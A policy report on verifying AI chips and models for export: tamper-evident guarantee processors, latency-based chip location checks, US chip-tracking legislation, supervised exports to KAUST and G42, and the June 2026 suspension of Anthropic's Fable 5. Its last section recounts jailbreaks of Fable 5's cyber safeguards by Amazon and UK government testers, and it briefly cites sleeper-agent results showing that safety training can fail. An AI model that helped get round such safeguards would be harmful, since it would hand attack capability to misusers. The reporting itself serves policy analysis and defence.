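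Foreign buyers can apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest models, and the company suspended access for everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that allied users learned they could lose a frontier model overnight. It predicts that this will push other countries towards open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

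## Chips that can prove where they are and what they do

Governments and foreign buyers distrust each other over AI chips as well as models. The US government wants assurance that exported chips stay with the buyers it approved, and those buyers want assurance that nobody in America can switch the chips off. Special hardware built around each chip might eventually help with both concerns, and could also prove facts about the model running on the chip. The full design is still being researched, but checks on a chip's location are already in use. In December 2026, Congress was considering a defence bill with new rules for tracking chips.

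### A second processor to check the first

The most ambitious design comes from Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, the IFP essay with the odometer comparison. Three reports from 2025 describe it in more detail under the name flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It adds four parts to an AI chip:

- A *guarantee processor*, an extra processor that encrypts data, runs the checks and signs the results.
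- An interlock on the AI chip's data path, which lets the guarantee processor check what the chip is doing without trusting the rest of the machine.
- An enclosure that detects physical or electrical tampering, then wipes the secrets inside and disables the chip.
- A secure way to update the guarantee processor, both to fix security flaws and to change the rules it applies.

The protected areas on today's chips already do some of this, and the enclosure is meant to block the physical attacks they can't stop. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to train a model beyond a set amount of computing without a licence.

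Suppose a developer tells the hospital that its model passed a test for leaking patient data and hasn't changed since. With this hardware, the proof could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each guarantee processor its own signing key, which never leaves the enclosure.
2. The developer loads the model. As the weights pass the interlock, the guarantee processor computes their fingerprint.
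3. The tester loads the questions and the program that marks the answers, encrypted so that the developer can't read them. The guarantee processor computes a fingerprint of these too.
4. The chip runs the test. The guarantee processor signs a short statement that the model with the first fingerprint passed the test with the second. Everything else stays secret.
5. Months later, the hospital wants to send its notes to a data centre. A guarantee processor there computes the fingerprint of the weights in use and signs a fresh report, and the hospital's software compares this fingerprint with the one in the test statement.

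If the developer has altered even one weight, the fingerprints differ. But the developer could relax a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions, so the fingerprint has to cover those as well. A frontier model is spread over many chips, and each guarantee processor would have to certify its own share. The hospital still depends on the quality of the test.

Cryptography alone can prove some of these claims on ordinary chips. Ammann and Dalrymple call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. FlashProve has since greatly reduced their computing overhead, but it is still too high for everyday use.

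### Which claims are realistic

The claims this hardware might support vary greatly in difficulty.

| Claim | What the hardware has to establish | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in an approved place | Its distance from a known server | Already in use, as software |
| The machine is running the approved model | Fingerprints of the weights and software | Partly available, but weak against physical attack |
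| The model passed a certain test | The same fingerprints, plus the result | Small pilots on existing chips |
| Training used no more than a certain amount of computing | A total for every chip involved | Harder, because a developer could leave some chips out |
| Training left out certain data | The content of everything the model learned from | Speculative |

The last claim is so hard to prove because it asserts that something is absent. A guarantee processor could fingerprint each training document and later show that a particular collection was used. To show that none of the documents would help anyone make a biological weapon, a program inside the enclosure would have to read all of them and recognise the dangerous ones. It would probably miss some, and the developer could do part of the training on older chips without a guarantee processor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more hopeful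 about proving where training data came from, which is easier because it doesn't require judging every document.

Ammann and Dalrymple describe claims about a model's training as more ambitious than the rest. One of their examples is proof that a model has had safety training. Hardware might be able to record that the training took place, but the sleeper-agent experiments showed that safety training doesn't always work.

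The essay proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million, the price of just 1,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. The programme could follow the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency, with several teams trying different ideas. Or it could be a focused research organisation, a single non-profit team set up to solve one technical problem. Either would work in the open and produce a prototype that runs in realistic conditions. Industry would then turn it into a product.

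The $30 million wouldn't pay for that last stage, in which a chip maker would have to rebuild its most profitable product around an enclosure that can disable the chip. Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that the market would develop this technology on its own, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. A successful prototype would show that the design works, but it might still take a law or a group of large customers to give chip makers a reason to build it.

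### Measuring distance by delay

Location checks need much less new hardware. A landmark, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 1,500 km in that time, or about 1,000 km through optical fibre.

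| Time until the reply | Furthest the chip can be at the speed of light | Furthest through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

The fibre figure is usually more realistic, but a careful checker should use the larger one, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

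Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has promised to keep its chips there, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and the mainland is further, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is in neither. It doesn't prove the chip is in Malaysia, since parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within range. Buyers near China need much closer landmarks. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within roughly 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out.

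Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. If a busy network turns a 2-millisecond reply into a 40-millisecond one, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes Beijing. A slow reply therefore doesn't show whether the chip has been smuggled, so the landmark should test many times and use the fastest result. It can also subtract the time the chip needs to sign its reply, but if it subtracts one millisecond too much, the chip can be 150 km further away than the result suggests.

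If a smuggler moved the chip to Shenzhen, leaving a relay in Malaysia to pass messages on would not hide the move, because the chip in Shenzhen would still have to sign the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The relay could sign the reply itself only if the smuggler had extracted the chip's key, so the reliability of a location check depends on how well the key is protected.

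Location checks also have gaps that better timing can't fix. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre with no outside connection. And a chip that stays in Malaysia will pass every check even if a Chinese company rents it over the internet.

### Inspections and video calls

An inspector can visit the data centre and look for the chips that didn't respond. The inspector rarely needs to check every chip. If 5% of a company's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 from the full list has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Having each sampled chip sign a random number would also expose empty casings and false serial numbers.

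The main weakness of inspections is timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill calls inspections "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. With enough warning, a company could borrow chips from another site or hide whatever it doesn't want the inspector to see. Even a surprise visit shows only what was there that day, whereas a landmark can check every hour.

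A cheaper alternative is a video call in which an employee walks through the data centre and shows the inspector the chips. The inspector can choose which racks to see and, with no need to travel, can call at short notice. But the company controls the camera, so someone could film a different building or alter the video with AI. The inspector could make faking harder by asking for unpredictable actions, such as unplugging a particular machine while the landmark checks whether its chips stop responding.

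These methods work best together. Measuring signal delays can cheaply check the locations of thousands of chips, a video call can help explain why some haven't responded, and an inspector can visit the few sites where doubts remain.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Customers can use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool assesses location from signal delays and telemetry, data that servers report about themselves.

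On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that Nvidia's other new compliance measures particularly affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join the monitoring to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

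Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Because it is software, customers can use it on chips they already own, but it doesn't add a tamper-detecting enclosure. Nvidia has a conflict of interest, since it would be reporting on its own customers. The company says it will keep visiting sites to confirm that its products remain where they are allowed to be.

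Still, the tool is some evidence that companies will build verification technology themselves. Nvidia had a simple version ready before any law required it, although it made the tool compulsory for some customers only when Congress was close to acting.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

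The committee's version gives the department up to a year and lets it choose the mechanism. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists site inspections, signal-delay checks through a landmark, and certifications by an American company that it still securely controls the chips. An outsider can test the result of a signal check, but a certification is mainly the company's word, so the law's effect would depend heavily on which mechanism the department picked.

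The chip industry disputes that tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for basic location checks.

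On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act. The House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a group of chip bills the week before (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The tracking rules were not yet law on 9 December.

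CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, argues that location checks would help American companies export more. Without them, it says, the government has to choose between broad restrictions, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and generous exports, which let smugglers divert more chips. This is plausible for buyers in Malaysia, where the American worry is that the chips will be moved elsewhere. It doesn't apply to buyers in China, because the government may refuse them even if they are honest. The defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

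### Old chips and determined attackers

Any scheme that needs new hardware leaves out the chips already in data centres. Ammann and Dalrymple want to move quickly because the data centres of the next few years will hold most of the world's future AI hardware. If the total computing power of AI chips doubles every year, today's chips will supply only an eighth of it in three years. But they would still provide as much computing as the whole world has now, enough to train and run today's most dangerous models. Leaving out old chips is therefore a smaller problem for a customer, who can choose a data centre with new ones, than for a government trying to stop a determined rival.

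Physical possession also favours the attacker. A chip's owner can study it for months, break several samples while learning how the enclosure works, and try again. The enclosure should make extracting a signing key harder than it is on existing processors, but nobody can promise that it will defeat every attack.

How much a break-in matters depends on the claim the chip is meant to prove. A smuggler with 1,000 chips needs 1,000 keys to make them all appear to be in Malaysia, so an enclosure that costs $50,000 to defeat could make smuggling a $30,000 chip unprofitable. A developer who wants to fake a test result may need only one key, and a thief who wants to copy a model's weights may have to succeed only once. The same enclosure could therefore be good enough for tracking exports but inadequate for protecting a frontier model in an unfriendly country.

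### The fear of built-in control

Foreign buyers may worry more that the hardware could be used against them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches.

The guarantee processor's design gives this fear some basis. The enclosure disables the chip if it detects tampering, so the buyer could lose an expensive machine to a false alarm. The parts list doesn't include a remote off-switch, but whoever controls the updates could presumably add a rule that stops the chip unless it receives a new licence every month. After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, other governments won't easily dismiss that possibility.

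Ammann and Dalrymple want the design to be open so that independent experts can look for hidden weaknesses and backdoors. This would help, but a published design doesn't prove that the manufacturer followed it, so buyers would also want to take apart some finished chips. A simpler solution is hardware that can report but can't disable anything. The US government would then learn of a breach only afterward, but many buyers would probably find such a chip easier to accept.

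Reports can also become a form of surveillance. The essay presents the hardware as an alternative to intrusive oversight, because a chip can confirm that its owner is following a rule without revealing anything else. CAIS Action Fund similarly says that signal-delay checks don't enable government surveillance, and the delay itself does reveal only a rough distance. But Fleet Intelligence also uses telemetry, so buyers have good reason to ask what that includes and who receives it.

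How well a guarantee processor protects privacy depends on who decides what the chip has to prove. A hospital might want proof that its data centre runs the right model. A government could use the same hardware to find out whether a company is running a banned model, or how much computing power a rival country's laboratories use. Even if each answer is only a yes or no, enough of them would reveal a great deal.

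As a safeguard, any change to the rules could require several signatures, including one from the buyer or its government. Security fixes could then go out separately, so that a buyer who refused a new rule would still get them. However, the essay also calls for hardware that can adapt to "evolving policy needs". A buyer can rely less on the rules it agreed to if a government can easily change them after the sale.

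## Exporting AI computing power under verified conditions

The US government can already require evidence from buyers of AI chips, because exporting advanced chips to many countries requires its permission. A Saudi university and an Emirati AI company have obtained such chips by accepting close supervision. Both had money and strong political backing, so their success only weakly suggests that a poorer buyer with equally good controls would also get permission.

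### Why American licences matter abroad

Running a large model takes specialised chips, and most countries make none. To use an advanced model, a hospital in Jakarta must therefore usually send its notes to a data centre abroad or to one in Indonesia that runs on imported chips. Either way, an American company, usually Nvidia, probably designed the chips.

American export law also covers many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Jakarta can therefore need an American licence. If the American government refuses one, every Indonesian firm that would have rented time on that chip has to find computing power elsewhere.

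China is one alternative to American suppliers. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models in nine more countries in April 2026, including Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Like CAIS Action Fund, the white paper predicts that buyers who can't get American technology will turn to such suppliers. In response, it proposes building checks into each data centre from the start.

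### From national quotas to individual deals

The Biden administration tried to set one export-control system for the whole world with its AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the rule in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, companies could send advanced chips to 18 allies and partners without applying for a licence each time. Most other countries could get limited amounts this way, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get none.

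BIS measured these amounts in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A data-centre company could avoid its host country's limit on chip imports by becoming a "validated end user", a status for operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted. According to BIS guidance, chips that an ordinary company imported under a licence counted against the country's allowance, but a validated company got its own allowance. Vetting would therefore have increased the number of chips a country could import, giving access in exchange for evidence, as supporters of verification want.

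The rule also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but exempted open-weight models. Without the licence requirement, a foreign company could have avoided the chip limits by training a model in America and taking the weights home.

The system was never tested. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. A draft replacement went to the White House for review in early 2026, but the administration withdrew it in March. Alvarez & Marsal says officials reportedly disagreed about how buyers would qualify, how to treat allies and how to enforce the rules.

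In the meantime, the government decided individual cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for some sales to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. A buyer can offer evidence that it screens its customers, but no evidence about the buyer will raise the cap on shipments.

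The administration also began promoting exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data services, models, security and applications. The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

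On 16 November, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, one of them led by the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign buyers. Packages that buyers choose get a faster export-control review and priority for federal financing. A second phase, for companies that want approval for a single deal, opened for applications on 30 November.

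This is a list of approved sellers, so it doesn't yet show whether more countries will get chips. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Judging the programme by that standard would require identifying buyers who couldn't have got chips without it.

### Chips that reach China anyway

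American officials have good reason to doubt buyers' promises. The research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, which Alvarez & Marsal puts at roughly a third of China's AI computing power. One newer chip can count as several H100s in these estimates.

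Smuggled chips' share of China's total depends heavily on where the true number falls in this range. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 1.3 million H100 equivalents from other sources, such as legal imports and its own factories. If that number is held fixed, smuggled chips would make up about 18% of the total at the low end of the range and 55% at the high end.

At $30,000 per H100, the chips in the median estimate would be worth about $20 billion. Known cases are much smaller. In 2024, journalists documented eight smuggling networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges that the public evidence is incomplete and that American intelligence agencies have not published a full assessment.

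The white paper takes the smuggling as proof that export controls matter, since nobody would spend so much to get around a harmless rule. This is partly convincing, because smuggling suggests that China can't get all the chips it wants legally, but it doesn't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The smuggling also shows that a buyer's signature on a form is poor evidence of where a chip will end up.

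Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent the chips instead of smuggling them. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese developer chips that Nvidia couldn't ship to Shenzhen.

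### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts rentals of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Suppliers must get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with "significant" computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

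"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers all data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings.

A Chinese developer could stay under the limit and still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which drew worldwide attention to the company, though not one that needs tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. On 760 chips of that speed, the same training would take about 3,670 hours, or five months.

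The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

| Who wants the chips | Does the November rule require a licence? |
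|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers | Yes |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if the supplier files reports |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A Malaysian cloud company that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | Yes, because of where it is |

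The first two rows show how much depends on nationality. The Malaysian company may screen its customers more carefully than the American one, but only the Malaysian company has to apply for a licence. BIS could defend this by arguing that American courts can more easily reach an American company that breaks the rules. Even so, the Super Micro charges concern an American company's co-founder. The application at least gives the Malaysian company a chance to present its evidence.

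That evidence has to cover ownership. If the customer is a start-up registered in Singapore with a parent company in Hangzhou, the data centre has to discover this from company registers, contracts and bank details, because data from the chips can't show who owns the firm renting them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes suspicions about one intermediary, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Some of the chips may have gone to China, and American and Singaporean authorities have investigated.

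The data centre operator's duty continues after the sale. If the operator starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company a year later, it needs a licence then. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they risk losing access to future chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legality of some earlier rentals, which may worry operators who relied on the bureau's 2009 advice.

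BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. An honest operator in Malaysia could then lose access because its government failed to stop a dishonest one. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, along with the licence requirement for model weights.

### What KAUST and G42 accepted

Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) has a supercomputer called Shaheen III. In June 2026, the part of it that uses GPUs was the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East and the 22nd fastest in the world. KAUST needed an American licence for the chips, and the licence set conditions on who could use them and for what.

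Alvarez & Marsal gives the main account of these arrangements and has a stake in them. The Commerce Department approved the firm as KAUST's outside security consultant, and some of its staff helped design G42's controls while working elsewhere. The firm discloses both roles and proposes making outside oversight a permanent part of the export system, which would bring firms like itself more work.

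The white paper describes the controls in general terms and leaves the detailed list to a later annex. Going by that description, a KAUST geneticist who wanted to train a model on genome data would go through roughly these steps:

1. She submits a proposal to a review committee. KAUST has had such a committee since 2009, and extended its work to cover the licence's requirements on AI models, data and prohibited uses.
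2. Staff check the identity and affiliations of everyone on her team, including people who will connect from elsewhere.
3. The university gives the team access for this project only.
4. While the team works, the university monitors who connects and what they run, and has to report anything suspicious.
5. If she wants to send the trained weights abroad, separate controls apply, because the weights carry away some of what the chips produced.

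The university also has to account for the hardware. It keeps an inventory by serial number, records who has handled each item from purchase to disposal, and checks periodically that nothing is missing. The outside consultant monitors these controls continuously and reports on them to the American government.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, works under similar controls in what it calls a regulated technology environment, developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 automates more of the checking than KAUST, which relies heavily on committees, so a commercial cloud company with thousands of customers could more easily copy G42's approach. Alvarez & Marsal says BIS has referred to G42's system as a model for future licences.

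Some breaches of these controls would be obvious, such as missing chips, an unscreened user, a project with a military purpose, or weights sent abroad without permission. Others would be harder to classify. If a geneticist lends her password to a visiting student for an afternoon, that could count as a minor lapse to correct or as an illegal transfer of computing power to a foreign national. A buyer would want to know which before signing, because it could lose its licence and therefore its next generation of chips.

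The white paper's evidence that the controls work is mostly about performance, such as Shaheen III's ranking and G42's Arabic language model, Jais 2. These successes suggest that supervision doesn't prevent useful research, but they don't show that it keeps the wrong people out. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many applicants KAUST and G42 turned away, how many alerts they investigated and what the consultant found. The paper also cites the world ranking of a G42 cluster in Buffalo, New York, but this is little evidence about exports because the chips never left the United States.

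What people do with the chips is the hardest thing to check. An inspector would learn most by reading customers' data, but a hospital renting the machine wouldn't want its patient notes read, and data-protection law might forbid it. Confidential computing protects the notes, but it also hides the work from an inspector looking for weapons research. Alvarez & Marsal calls this problem only partly solved. An approved customer can also sell its own service to people the data centre never sees, so vetting the customers may not be enough to rule out prohibited users.

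### Who can afford to qualify

The KAUST and G42 cases support the claim that governments will ease restrictions when they get good evidence. Both organisations needed licences, accepted unusually close checks, and got their chips. KAUST reportedly met its research timetable, so the checks did not delay the project.

But besides the evidence they offered, both had, by Alvarez & Marsal's own account, head-of-state backing, years to design their systems, individually negotiated licence conditions and steady expert advice. The firm calls them "flagship proofs, not yet a population" and expects that the next buyers won't have the same advantages. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have since received approval for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips under agreements between governments. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with Qatar, another rich Gulf state, for tens of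 billions of dollars of chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Diplomacy and verification coincided in these cases, so it is hard to tell which one persuaded Washington. Wealth alone doesn't guarantee easy access, since Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and its companies now need licences. It would be easier to judge the effect of verification from a poor country with excellent controls and no special relationship with Washington, or from a favoured country with bad controls. If the first got chips and the second didn't, verification would be the main explanation.

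Cost also favours large buyers. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to qualify and begin work, and that the controls would make up a single-digit percentage of its total cost. At 5%, a $1 billion programme would have $50 million for lawyers, security staff and outside consultants. A university with a $20 million cluster would have only $1 million, and much of the work, such as designing the system and hiring an overseer, doesn't shrink in proportion. People who understand export law, AI security and cloud computing are also scarce everywhere.

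The white paper recommends lighter checks for small or low-risk projects, which would help that university. A well-supervised data centre shared by a whole region would also help, because the hospital in Jakarta could rent from it without going through the licensing process itself. The hospital would still have to pass the operator's screening, and its notes might have to leave Indonesia.

Buyers can't prepare well for conditions that keep changing. A company that began qualifying in January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule appeared, would finish between January 2026 and January 2028. By November 2026, the government had dropped that rule, withdrawn its replacement and issued a third set of requirements. Alvarez & Marsal considers consistent policy the most important condition for investment. It hopes that a buyer's record of good controls will keep its value when the rules change, but that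 depends on a new administration accepting evidence the buyer collected for the previous one.

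## Government restrictions on who may use a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The restriction cut off access in one evening, whereas export rules for chips often take months to affect a buyer. The government lifted the bar 18 days later, partly because of new evidence, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made several promises.

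### How export law reaches an online model

American export law covers information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to email a controlled design abroad or to show it to a foreign engineer in Texas. The law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. This rule applies to engineers on temporary visas but not to permanent residents.

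BIS usually publishes its rules, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the government has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

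It isn't clear that using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled information, so sending them to a foreign user could be an export.
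- **Any use of the model.** Export rules haven't traditionally covered software that people use online. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that using a model is enough to count as an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release of it, and a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code. The government could answer that a rival can use distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation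 an export.

The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. BIS announced a remote-access rule in November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), but the rule covers chips and servers, so it doesn't settle the question for models.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

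Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary, and the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited deals with such users from a defined set of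 countries, but his order also covered civilians and people from other countries, such as Canada.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). The company disabled both models that night but kept its older models online.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

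Lutnick removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

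### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the privacy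 association IAPP.

Anthropic gave its first account on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had seen one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5.

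Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported technique added little to what attackers already had. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and Amazon says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

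Other testers had made progress against Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic says nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

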